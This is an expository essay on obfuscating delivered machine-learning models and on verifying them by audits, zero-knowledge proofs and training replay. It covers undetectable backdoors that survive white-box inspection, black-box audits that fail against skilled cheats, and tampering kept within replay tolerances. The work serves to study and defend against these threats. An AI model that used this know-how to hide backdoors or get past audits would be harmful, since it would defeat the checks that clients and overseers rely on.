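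Barak notes that quantum computers can break systems based on discrete logarithms (finding x from g^x), but that nobody knows how to use them to break LWE. SXDH fails if attackers can find discrete logarithms, so the four-assumption proof would not hold against a large quantum computer. The consultancy can't recall a delivered file, so a client could keep it until such a computer exists. This matters little for a loan model that will be out of date in a few years, but more for a training method that the firm expects to use for decades.

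The construction shows that iO is possible if the assumptions are true, but it doesn't give firms a usable tool. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) write in *Diamond iO* that iO "remains far from practical".

### The honest obfuscated pipeline

Cryptographers define iO for circuits that process bits, whereas a neural network does arithmetic on numbers such as salaries. Kalavasis and colleagues link the two in what they call the honest obfuscated pipeline, which has four steps:

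1. The firm trains a network in any way it likes.
2. It converts the network into a Boolean circuit.
3. It obfuscates the circuit with iO.
4. It converts the obfuscated circuit back into a neural network and delivers it.

To convert the network into a circuit, the firm scales each input to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps its first k binary digits. The circuit then performs the network's calculation on those digits and produces a binary output. Suppose changing every input by at most d never changes the network's output by more than L × d. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the circuit's output then differs from the network's by at most L/2^k. Their bounds also show that converting the circuit back into a network adds an error of at most 6L/2^k, so the delivered model's output differs from the trained model's by at most 7L/2^k.

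For a loan model with L = 10 and k = 20, this is about 0.00007, or 0.007 percentage points in the predicted probability of default. The bank would decide differently only for applicants within that distance of its cut-off, so the delivered model behaves almost exactly like the trained one. Each extra binary digit halves the error but makes the circuit larger. A language model's inputs are already discrete pieces of text, so its conversion doesn't require this rounding.

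The firm can convert a circuit back into a network because simple units can imitate gates. For example, if a and b are bits, a AND b equals max(0, a + b − 1), which a standard unit can compute. The client receives an ordinary-looking network and can list every layer and weight, but these come from the gates of the obfuscated circuit, not from the design the firm trained.

Kalavasis and colleagues use these conversions to prove that if iO exists for Boolean circuits, an obfuscation procedure exists for neural networks. The last conversion can't reveal anything that iO had hidden, since anyone with the obfuscated circuit could do it themselves. The time all the steps take grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size and the precision, which is efficient in theory but could still be far too slow for a bank.

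Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if honest firms follow this pipeline, a dishonest firm could hide a backdoor even from a client with white-box access. Obfuscation therefore also makes models harder to audit.

### What the firm and the client would gain

Today, a company that wants to keep its model's weights secret usually runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it, as many developers of large language models do. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that with obfuscation, these companies could deliver the model itself without revealing more than its answers already do. The client would run the model on its own machines, so the firm would no longer pay for the computing to answer queries.

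The bank would also benefit, because it could assess applications without sending customers' salaries and addresses to the consultancy, and the model would keep working if the consultancy went out of business. The consultancy would not have to explain how it chose its features or designed its network. Kalavasis and colleagues also expect obfuscation to stop clients from reusing parts of the network and to rule out the easier attacks that readable weights allow.

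Even a perfect virtual black box would not stop the bank from copying the file and giving it to another lender. Barak and colleagues point out that anyone who has an obfuscated program can output a copy of it. The other lender would not understand the model, but could use it to assess loans. The consultancy would have to rely on its contract to prevent this, as it would with a readable model.

The firm might also want to put a hidden mark in each client's copy so that it could trace leaks. Barak and colleagues proved that efficient iO is incompatible with even a weak form of watermarking if the mark leaves the program's outputs unchanged, because anyone could apply iO to a marked program and get a result indistinguishable from the iO version of an unmarked one. The firm could still mark a copy by changing the model's answer to a secretly chosen input, but a client that discovered the change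 might reasonably suspect a backdoor.

### What iO does not guarantee

Kalavasis and colleagues describe these benefits in terms of the virtual black box, an ideal they quote from the paper that proved no method can achieve it for every program. Their pipeline uses iO, which guarantees less. iO hides only the differences between programs that compute the same function, so it provably protects a secret if some equivalent program, no larger than the padded original, doesn't reveal it.

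| What the firm wants to hide | Is there an equivalent program that doesn't reveal it? | Does iO guarantee to hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes or unused parts left in the model | Yes, the same program without them | Yes |
| Which of several equivalent designs it used | Yes, any of the other designs | Yes, if it pads them to the same size |
| Intermediate quantities that would help with other tasks | Unknown | Not unless such a program exists |
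| Training records that anyone can infer from the outputs | No | No |

The third row contains some of the consultancy's most valuable secrets. Suppose its network calculates a measure of how stable an applicant's income is. If there is a way to compute the same loan decisions without revealing this measure, iO will hide it. But if every program of reasonable size that makes those decisions reveals the measure to a skilled reader, the iO version will too. Nobody has shown which is true of real loan models, and the consultancy has no obvious way to find out.

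Barak describes the same problem with a program that contains a secret key and decrypts only emails about one project. Proving directly that iO protects the key seems to require an equivalent program that doesn't leak it, and if the programmer knew of one, they could have used it instead. Cryptographers have found ways around this. Garg and colleagues used iO to build encryption that allows this kind of selective reading, and researchers have since recovered many of the other uses of a virtual black box, though not all. But these results took extra work, and they apply to cryptographic tools designed with iO in mind. The consultancy's network is whatever its training produced, so a similar proof may not be available.

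iO also gives no direct guarantee about programs that compute different functions. If the consultancy trained one model on licensed data and another on data it had no right to use, the two would probably disagree about a few applicants. The definition of iO then doesn't rule out that someone could tell from the obfuscated file which of the two the bank had received. The best-possible argument still applies, so no other method of similar size would hide this better, but that would be little comfort to a firm facing a lawsuit.

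This gap is in what researchers have proved, and does not show that anyone can extract secrets from a model protected by iO. The impossibility theorem concerns contrived programs, and does not imply that iO would fail for a loan model. If a virtual black box is possible for ordinary loan models, the consultancy would get everything that Kalavasis and colleagues describe. Still, a firm that promised its data suppliers that an obfuscated model reveals nothing beyond its outputs would be promising more than anyone can prove.

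Even that promise wouldn't cover attacks that use only the model's outputs, which Kalavasis and colleagues concede that obfuscation doesn't prevent. Besides membership inference, these include model inversion, which reconstructs features of the training data from a model's answers. Such attacks may be easier against a delivered model than a hosted one. A consultancy that hosts its model can limit queries, look for suspicious patterns and cut off a client. Once the bank has its own copy, the consultancy can't monitor its queries, and the bank can submit as many as its computers can handle, which at 1,000 per second would be more than 86 million a day.

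## The case for letting the client or an auditor look inside

Researchers who study AI audits often argue that auditors should see more than a system's outputs. Obfuscation conflicts with this demand because it prevents anyone from inspecting the model itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that a rigorous auditor needs the model's weights and the records of how its developer made it, as well as the ability to submit queries. The paper is mainly about the proprietary systems of large AI developers, but the bank could make the same demand of its consultancy.

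### What each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues describe several levels of access between black-box and white-box. With grey-box access, an auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. With what they call "de facto" white-box access, the auditor can run any calculation on the weights but can't copy them. Casper and colleagues treat access to information about how the developer built and tested the model as a separate category, because even the complete weights don't include that information.

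An auditor with the weights can search for failures by the same efficient method as a dishonest applicant. A single calculation, the gradient, gives the effect on the output of a small change to each input. According to Casper and colleagues, many black-box methods are indirect versions of this one. Some estimate the gradient from many queries, while others develop an attack on a different model with public weights and then try it on the target.

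The auditor can also change the quantities the network computes on the way to its answer. If the loan model has an internal measure of income stability, the auditor can raise it directly and see whether the model approves the loan, without first finding an application that would raise it. Casper and colleagues recommend this for failures that are hard to find by searching through inputs, such as backdoors. A failure found this way may be a false alarm, because there may be no real application that would produce the altered values.

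White-box access can also provide evidence that a model does not do something. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might change its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect examples and judge whether it is pandering, but one who can see its internal quantities can train a simple classifier to guess from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model is less likely to be using that information. A bank could run the same check for an applicant's ethnicity. A failed classifier would not be conclusive, because a better one might succeed, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

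The client or an auditor can also train the model further on a few new examples, which can bring back abilities that the developer tried to remove. This check matters more for a general-purpose language model than for a loan model, which has few abilities that could be hidden.

The development records help the auditor decide what to test. If they show that the consultancy trained the model almost entirely on borrowers from large cities, the auditor would test rural applicants first. The records can also help the auditor trace a fault to its cause, and Casper and colleagues expect developers who must show their records to take fewer risks. But the records come from the consultancy itself, which would be unlikely to document a backdoor it had planted, so complete and tidy records are stronger evidence that the firm is competent than that it is honest.

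Casper and colleagues make a strong case that access to the weights makes an auditor's search more efficient. They are less convincing about hidden backdoors, because much of the research they cite concerns weaknesses that arose by accident, while a firm selling a model may have carefully hidden something. Whether inspectors do find planted behaviour is a question for experiments. The paper itself calls white-box access and records necessary for rigour but not sufficient.

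When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, the known outside audits of leading AI systems had relied on queries and limited documentation. Some companies wanted to keep it that way. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may increase trust in a system without good grounds. A bank that received a certificate from a black-box auditor might stop looking for backdoors, even though the auditor's tests could not have found a well-made one.

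### When queries are enough

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more sympathetic to black-box audits. They regard black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have, and ask what would justify further access. They compare four things a developer could reveal: the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without the weights, and the trained model. Only the trained model gives direct evidence of how the system behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently.

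Cen and Alur use Facebook's news feed as an example of why it can be useful to examine the training procedure. Around 2017, the system that ranked posts gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the procedure might have made the company reconsider. But an auditor who knew only the procedure could not have predicted exactly what the system would show its users.

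Queries also have practical advantages. The bank could run the same tests on models from three competing consultancies, whatever the models' designs, and repeat them after each update. The firm doesn't have to reveal its methods, and testers need less technical skill. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model, so a firm has the most reason to withhold the records that Casper and colleagues want.

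The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. They object to routinely demanding access to the entire training process. How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is meant to establish. They express this as a function g, where a model f complies with a requirement if g(f) ≤ 0.

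Some requirements concern averages, which an auditor can estimate from a sample. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools to compare how often they select people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the bank's model approves about 70% of applicants, testing it on 5,000 applicants from each of two groups would measure the gap between their approval rates to within about 1.8 percentage points (the 95% margin), so access to the weights would add little.

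A ban on backdoors concerns the worst case instead. Cen and Alur write a requirement of this kind as:

g(f) = max ℓ(f(x), x) − η, with the maximum taken over all x in S

Here S is the set of inputs that matter, ℓ measures the harm done by the model's output on input x, and η is the most harm the auditor will tolerate. If S includes every application someone could submit, a single one that triggers a backdoor breaks the rule. A random sample gives a good estimate of the average harm but may be almost useless for estimating the maximum.

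### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the auditor presumes the model complies, the firm passes unless someone proves otherwise, so it does best to hand over as little data as it can. If the auditor presumes the model does not comply, the firm has to supply enough evidence to clear itself. Cen and Alur point out that Local Law 144 calls for "statistically significant" audits without saying which presumption applies.

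The same framework shows that a black-box audit can do little against a skilled cheat. Suppose the auditor presumes that the consultancy's model has no backdoor and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest firm. A good test would catch far more than 5% of dishonest firms. But a model with an undetectable backdoor fails the test no more often than an honest model does, so the auditor would catch only about 5% of the firms that had planted one, the same share it would catch by accusing one firm in twenty at random.

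Reversing the presumption doesn't make the test any better. If the auditor wanted to clear no more than 5% of the models with undetectable backdoors, it could clear only about 5% of the models from honest firms. But if the bank refused to buy any model that hadn't passed, an honest consultancy that usually failed the audit would have a strong reason to offer more access. This would help only if the extra access made it easier to tell honest firms from dishonest ones.

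### Why the delivered weights may not help

If honest firms normally obfuscate their models with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a client cannot tell a backdoored model from an honest one, even with the full weights. Kalavasis and colleagues proved this in 2024, assuming that iO and one-way functions exist.

A client could therefore get access to a model's internals and gain nothing from it. Suppose the bank's contract entitled it to the architecture and all the weights. The consultancy could fully meet this term by delivering an obfuscated network. The bank's auditor could then run every white-box method that Casper and colleagues describe, but only on the obfuscated network.

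The table lists the main checks and the least access each requires, following Casper and colleagues. The last column is an inference from what obfuscation is supposed to do.

| Check | Least access required | If the auditor has only the obfuscated model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests and trial-and-error searches | Queries | Works as before |
| Searches guided by the gradient | Use of the weights, without copying them | The auditor can run the calculation, but it can't expose an undetectable backdoor |
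| Study of internal quantities | Use of the weights, without copying them | The auditor sees parts of the obfuscated circuit, which may mean nothing to a reader |
| Further training | Use of the weights, without copying them | Probably of little use, since obfuscation is meant to prevent reuse |
| Review of data, code and design decisions | The firm's records | Works as before, if the firm shows them |

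A client that wants an inspection should therefore ask for the model as it was before obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that every kind of training would let a firm plant a backdoor that survives white-box inspection, which is why they limit their result to firms that obfuscate. This is encouraging for inspectors of readable models, but Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that with certain training methods, a backdoor can go undetected even by someone who reads the original weights.

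Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that their result is also theoretical, and they leave open whether weaker cryptographic tools would hide a backdoor equally well. Since iO is not yet practical, an obfuscated model delivered today is probably protected by something much simpler, and the client can't use the theorem to judge how much that protection hides.

### An auditor who sees the model first

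As a compromise, the firm could show the readable model to an auditor who has promised secrecy, then deliver the obfuscated version to the client. This would let the auditor inspect the model while the firm keeps its methods from the client. The client would have to rely on the auditor's report, but a client without expertise would have to rely on somebody's judgement anyway.

Casper and colleagues describe three ways to keep an auditor from leaking what it sees. One is technical. The model stays on the firm's servers, and the auditor sends calculations to run on it. The auditor might first develop its tests on a mock model that it can examine freely. Such a system is hard to design well because some harmless-looking results would let the auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure in which the firm can object to particular requests and someone rules on the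 objections.

Alternatively, the auditor can work on the firm's premises with full access to the model. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The third way is to bind the auditor legally, as with financial auditors, who sign confidentiality agreements, follow common professional standards and must avoid conflicts of interest. The consultancy could combine all three, for example by having the auditor sign a confidentiality agreement and work in its office on a computer with no outside connection.

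Casper and colleagues argue that these measures could make an auditor no more likely to leak secrets than the firm's own staff, and perhaps less likely, because competitors regularly try to recruit AI researchers. This seems right for files, which the firm can keep on its premises, but is less certain for ideas, which neither an auditor nor a client's own analyst can forget. The consultancy would have good reason to refuse an auditor who also built models for sale, or who planned to join a company that did.

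The client has a different worry, that a dishonest firm could train a clean model for the auditor and deliver an obfuscated version of another. Cen and Alur raise a general form of this problem in their list of open questions about auditing, which includes how to guarantee that evidence from an audit reflects the system's behaviour in use. Obfuscation makes the problem worse because someone inspecting the delivered file can't tell which model the firm started with.

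Comparing the two models' outputs would not confirm that the delivered version came from the model the auditor had inspected, for the same reason that testing can't find a well-made backdoor. The auditor would need some other way to confirm it.

One possibility is to repeat the obfuscation. The procedure below is an inference from how obfuscators work, not a published protocol. An obfuscator makes random choices, but on a computer these come from a string of random bits. Someone who runs the same program on the same model with the same string will get exactly the same file. The firm and the auditor could use this as follows:

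1. The auditor inspects the readable model and keeps it on a machine that the firm can't alter without the auditor's knowledge.
2. The firm obfuscates the model and records the random string it used.
3. The auditor repeats the obfuscation with the same string, using its own copy of the obfuscation program.
4. The auditor computes a fingerprint of the result and sends it to the client. (A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and it is infeasible to find two files with the same one.)
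5. The client computes the fingerprint of the file it received and compares the two.

If the fingerprints match, the client has the version made from the inspected model. The client learns nothing else about the firm's methods, because it could have computed the fingerprint of its own file without help. If the two files differ by even one bit, the fingerprints won't match, and the client should reject the delivery until the firm explains why.

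The auditor must also inspect the obfuscation program, or the firm could change the model while claiming only to protect it. When repeating the obfuscation, the auditor has to include the steps that convert the network into a circuit and back. The auditor should choose some of the random bits, because an obfuscator may make occasional errors and a firm that chose the whole string might be able to influence those errors. The auditor must keep the string as secret as the model, because anyone who knows it can test a guess about the original by obfuscating the guess and comparing the files.

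The procedure would work with iO or any other protective software that produces the same file from the same model and random string, including simpler methods that firms can already use. With iO, repeating the obfuscation would double an amount of computation that is already far too large. The auditor could avoid the repetition by supervising the original obfuscation on a machine it controlled and sending the file directly to the client. Cryptographic proofs might eventually let a firm show that the file matches the model without an auditor repeating the obfuscation.

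Every update would need the same treatment. If the consultancy retrained the model each quarter, the bank could not use a fingerprint from January to check the version it received in April. Inspecting only the changes would cost less, but retraining can alter every weight, so the auditor might find little in common between the two versions. The bank would also have to check the file its servers run, because somebody could replace the model after delivery.

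A matching fingerprint shows where the delivered file came from, but not whether the inspection was reliable. The auditor might be incompetent, or the consultancy might have bribed it. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, which the audited organisation hires, from third-party auditors, which it doesn't hire. A consultancy that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The bank would do better to choose and pay the auditor itself, and let the consultancy reject candidates who work for its competitors.

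### How the law divides secrecy from access

Laws that require audits deal with trade secrets in two main ways. Some exempt trade secrets from disclosure. Cen and Alur quote the California Consumer Privacy Act, which requires some businesses to submit risk assessments but adds that nothing in that section obliges them to divulge trade secrets. Other laws let the auditor see confidential information and require the auditor to protect it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo yearly independent audits that ensure adequate confidentiality and professional secrecy. The confidential auditor described above would fit the European approach, though neither law gives a bank the right to inspect a model it has bought.

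The Court of Justice of the European Union applied similar reasoning to credit scoring in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her credit insufficient. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score, said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

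An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive much more: the data about her, the formula, the value she scored on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its explanation was accurate. Like the bank's auditor, she needed a way to confirm that the company had used what it showed her.

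The Court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it had used and how. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, but it could be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law may not set a general rule against access whenever a trade secret is at risk, as Austrian law had done.

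The GDPR requires the staff of supervisory authorities to keep confidential information secret during and after their time in office. The Court's solution is therefore a confidential inspection by a public body. Unlike in the private arrangement, the company can't choose the inspector or refuse to take part.

This right belongs to the loan applicant, not to the bank as the consultancy's client. It could still affect the purchase, because a bank that makes automated decisions would normally have to answer the applicant. The bank could work out the effect of a higher salary by querying the model, even if it were obfuscated. But it couldn't describe the model's procedure from the obfuscated file, or give an authority a readable version it had never received. A bank in the EU should therefore ask the consultancy for a usable description of the model and a promise to show an authority the readable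 version on request. However, an authority settling a dispute over an explanation would not be looking for a backdoor and might not notice one.

American bank supervisors address bought models more directly, but only in non-binding guidance. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data or methodology that a bank would have if it had built the model itself. The agencies still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and to keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes.

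Under the guidance, the bank may have its own staff or outside parties validate the model, so it could use a confidential auditor. For some models, the agencies also consider it more practical to compare the model with others, or to measure how interpretable it is, than to review the underlying theory. A bank could compare an obfuscated loan model with a simple scorecard built by its own staff and investigate large disagreements. This could reveal poor work, but it would miss a backdoor that nobody used during the comparison.

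The guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic (able to act on its own), which would include the consultancy's loan model. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance places no duty on vendors, so an American bank that wants an auditor to see the readable model has to negotiate that access.

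The guidance may change again. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and said the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI.

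## Proving how a model was trained without showing it

A confidential auditor still has to see the model, and the client still has to trust the auditor. Cryptographers have proposed that the firm instead prove facts about the model in a way the client can check without seeing it. The benefit to the client depends on what the firm proves. If the consultancy proves that its model predicts defaults accurately, the bank learns about the model's quality. If it proves that it ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data and did nothing else, the bank also has a reason to think nobody planted a backdoor.

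### Proving that the model performs well

In 2021 Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification, named after the "probably approximately correct" standard in learning theory. A client with little data exchanges messages with a firm that has plenty but may lie. If the client accepts the result, then with high probability the model is nearly as good as the best model of the agreed type.

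A client can check a firm's answers by hiding questions it already knows the answers to among many others. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) calculate that to measure a model's error to within η, the client needs to send the firm about 1/η² cases to label and secretly know the correct labels for about 1/η of them. For a margin of one percentage point, the bank would send about 10,000 past applications and need to know the outcomes of only about 100, ignoring constant factors. The consultancy can't tell which answers the bank can check, so it risks being caught if it lies about many of them.

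This requires the firm to be online and answer new questions from every client. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) removes the need for this interaction. The firm publishes a model with a certificate, and any client can check both against a modest sample of its own data. If the client accepts, then with high probability the model is valid for that client's population, even if the firm trained it on a different one. A rural bank could therefore check a model the consultancy trained on city borrowers.

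The certificate lists the answers to the statistical queries that the training algorithm made on its data, such as how the average error would change if each weight changed slightly. Each query may depend on earlier answers, so training requires a lot of data. For k queries, the firm needs a sample that grows roughly with √k, while the client needs one that grows only with log k. With a million queries, √k is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of k is about 14.

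This certificate reduces only the amount of data the client needs. The client must still know the algorithm and rerun it using the listed answers, which takes about as long as the original computation. A consultancy that wanted to hide its method could not use this certificate.

Canetti and colleagues use competition instead. Two firms, at least one of them honest, each promote a model, and the client wants the better one. The client asks both firms for the two models' outputs and the right answers on a sample of cases. If the firms disagree about any value, the client checks one such value itself and then relies on the firm that was right. The client therefore checks at most one value, which helps when checking is expensive, as for a bank that can learn whether someone repays only by lending to them.

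In the simplest setting, where all inputs are equally likely and every error counts the same, the chosen model's error is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model. With ε = 0.1 and a better model that errs on 5% of cases, the bank's choice would err on at most 5.5%. For other distributions and measures of error, the factor rises to 3 + ε. Guarantees of this form can require the firms to do work that grows exponentially with input length, although a version that tolerates a small fixed error avoids this. The bank gets no guarantee if the two firms collude.

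None of these protocols is designed to hide the model's weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides a language model's weights by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the client that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The firm first sends a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test cases only after that, so the firm can't adjust the model to suit them. The firm then runs the committed model on the cases and proves that the score it reports is correct.

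To make such a proof, the firm's software expresses the computation as equations among committed numbers. The auditor's software checks combinations of these equations at random points, where a false result would almost certainly fail. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times include only the operations their prototype covers. Checking takes less than half a second. The auditor has to know the architecture, but doesn't see the weights or the training data.

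A firm could use this to prove its model's accuracy before the sale, but the proof would be no better at ruling out an undetectable backdoor than the bank's own held-out test.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A firm can also use zero-knowledge proofs to show how it trained the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that cover every step of each update: computing the model's outputs, computing how each weight contributed to the error, and changing the weights. The firm commits to its data and starting weights, then proves that each state of the model follows from the one before. It can combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run.

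Other proofs cover only one property of the training. The firm could prove, for example, that it added the noise that differential privacy requires. That would reassure the borrowers whose records it used, but wouldn't show whether the firm did anything else during training.

Proving time depends heavily on the model. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one update of an image network called VGG-11. At that rate, proving 10,000 updates would take about 104 days. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the network was a simplified version with 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that each of Kaizen's proofs also verifies the proof before it, so the client checks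 one proof of fixed size however long the training took.

Other designs are faster. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, quote less than a second per update for *zkDL* (2023) on a network of 10 million parameters. For large models, researchers mostly work only on fine-tuning, in which the firm trains an existing model further. They often leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small added component, called an adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per update for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice as large. Ten thousand updates would take about 47 and 87 hours. The client could check the final proof, which is about 4 megabytes, on a laptop in 0.2 seconds.

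Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model with current techniques. A bank's loan model may be much simpler. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* quotes 72 seconds to train and prove one pass of logistic regression, a standard method for credit scorecards, over about 262,000 records with 1,024 fields each. The proof was 350 megabytes. A consultancy that sold scorecards could probably produce such a proof, but scorecards are also the models with the fewest secrets to protect.

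The more serious difficulty is that the client has to know which training procedure the firm claims to have followed, because that procedure is part of the statement the client checks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training therefore don't hide the training process, which is often a trade secret. The consultancy could keep its data and weights from the bank, but would have to disclose how it trained the model.

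A proof of training also can't establish that the data were true. If the consultancy invented 1,000 borrowers who all repaid, it could still prove that it trained on them. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) show in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that zero-knowledge proofs can't cover all computations that depend on an outside source, such as human judgement or a physical experiment, but can if the source cryptographically signs each of its answers. If a credit bureau signed its repayment records, the consultancy could prove to the bank that it had trained only on signed records, without revealing them.

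### Recording the training and replaying parts of it

It is much cheaper to repeat some of the training than to prove all of it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* found replay about 220 times more efficient than Kaizen on a comparable task. Recent systems differ in the details, but most follow these steps:

1. The client and the firm agree on the starting model, the data, the settings and the source of any random numbers.
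2. The firm trains the model and saves its state at regular intervals.
3. It sends the client fingerprints of the saved states, which prevent it from changing them later.
4. The client chooses some intervals at random.
5. Someone the client trusts reruns the training from the start of each chosen interval and compares the result with the saved state at the end.

Each training interval must begin with the exact saved state that ended the previous one. The first must begin with the agreed starting model, and the last must end with the delivered model. Otherwise the firm could record an honest training run and deliver a different model.

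An honest replay rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and different processors add numbers in different orders, so the rounding errors differ. The checker has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest firm might try to hide its changes within that tolerance.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for clients who have a provider fine-tune a secret model. It divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few updates. It checks a block by replaying it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's owner and can attest what code it runs. The client learns whether the block passed but never sees the weights. Because each block is small, the TEE doesn't have to hold the whole model.

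Recording added 11% to 28% to the training time of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, and 18% to 36% to that of Llama-3.1-8B. Larger blocks reduced the added time. For Qwen3-14B, the firm also had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. Each check of a block took 30 seconds to two minutes. In tests, successful tampering with the weights required changes far larger than the rounding differences, so the tolerance gave the firm little room to cheat during training.

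*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) relies on a committee instead of special hardware. Each member replays the selected intervals, and the majority decides. The firm forfeits a deposit if it fails the audit. To set the tolerance, the researchers ran honest training on ten types of processor and measured how much the calculated weight adjustments differed.

The largest model the researchers tested was Qwen3-4B. It has 4 billion parameters, but they trained only about 25 million of them in the main test of computing overhead. In that test, a five-member committee replayed 5% of the run, and the whole system added 14.3% to the computation. Without verification, targeted tampering changed 86% of the chosen predictions in Qwen3-4B and all of them in two other models. Tampering constrained to stay within the tolerance changed none. In a separate test, tampering succeeded on all ten targets and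 changed the model's main accuracy score by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary test would not have revealed it.

The 0% success rate applies only to intervals that the committee replays. OVIG also assumes that the data and starting model are public, and it gives no privacy during audits. A bank could hardly publish its borrowers' records, so OVIG in its current form doesn't suit the loan model.

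Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses is designed to keep the firm's technique private. Software on the firm's own machine adds a signed record to a chain for every update and replays a random sample of the updates. Each record contains a fingerprint of the weights, which makes it hard to alter them secretly between updates. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1% of updates replayed, training a 2-billion-parameter model split across two graphics processors took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system almost always detected changes to the training data that were as large as other research had found necessary for effective poisoning.

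The client has to trust the software that signs the records, although it runs on a machine the firm controls. Liu and Sharma obfuscate this software to protect it, and describe the firm's inability to forge or alter its behaviour as an engineering assumption. Their formal proof instead assumes a secure cryptographic method of attestation, which would be slower. In the practical version, the client therefore relies on obfuscation to check the firm, without being sure how well it works.

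| | Jin and colleagues: AFTUNE | Su and colleagues: OVIG | Liu and Sharma: Training Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who replays the sample | A TEE on the provider's side | A committee | Software on the firm's machine |
| What the client must trust | The TEE and the starting model | An honest majority, a fair tolerance and financial incentives | The protected signing software |
| Largest language model tested | 14 billion parameters | 4 billion, with only part of it trained | 2 billion |
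| Added training time or computation | 11–36% on language models | 14.3% when replaying 5% | Up to 19% on the 2-billion-parameter model when replaying 1% |
| Who sees the data | The client, who supplies it | Everyone | The firm, unless it chooses to disclose |

### How many intervals the client should check

Suppose the firm divides its training into N intervals and falsifies k of them. If the client checks n intervals, choosing each at random from the full list, the chance of catching the firm is:

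1 − (1 − k/N)^n

If the consultancy falsified 10 of 1,000 intervals, 100 checks would have a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of catching it. With 300 checks, the chance would be about 95%. If it falsified only one interval, 100 checks would catch it about 10% of the time. If the client never checks the same interval twice, the first two figures rise to 65% and 97%.

| Intervals falsified out of 1,000 | 100 checks | 300 checks | 950 checks |
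|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 95% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

(The table assumes that all the checked intervals are different.)

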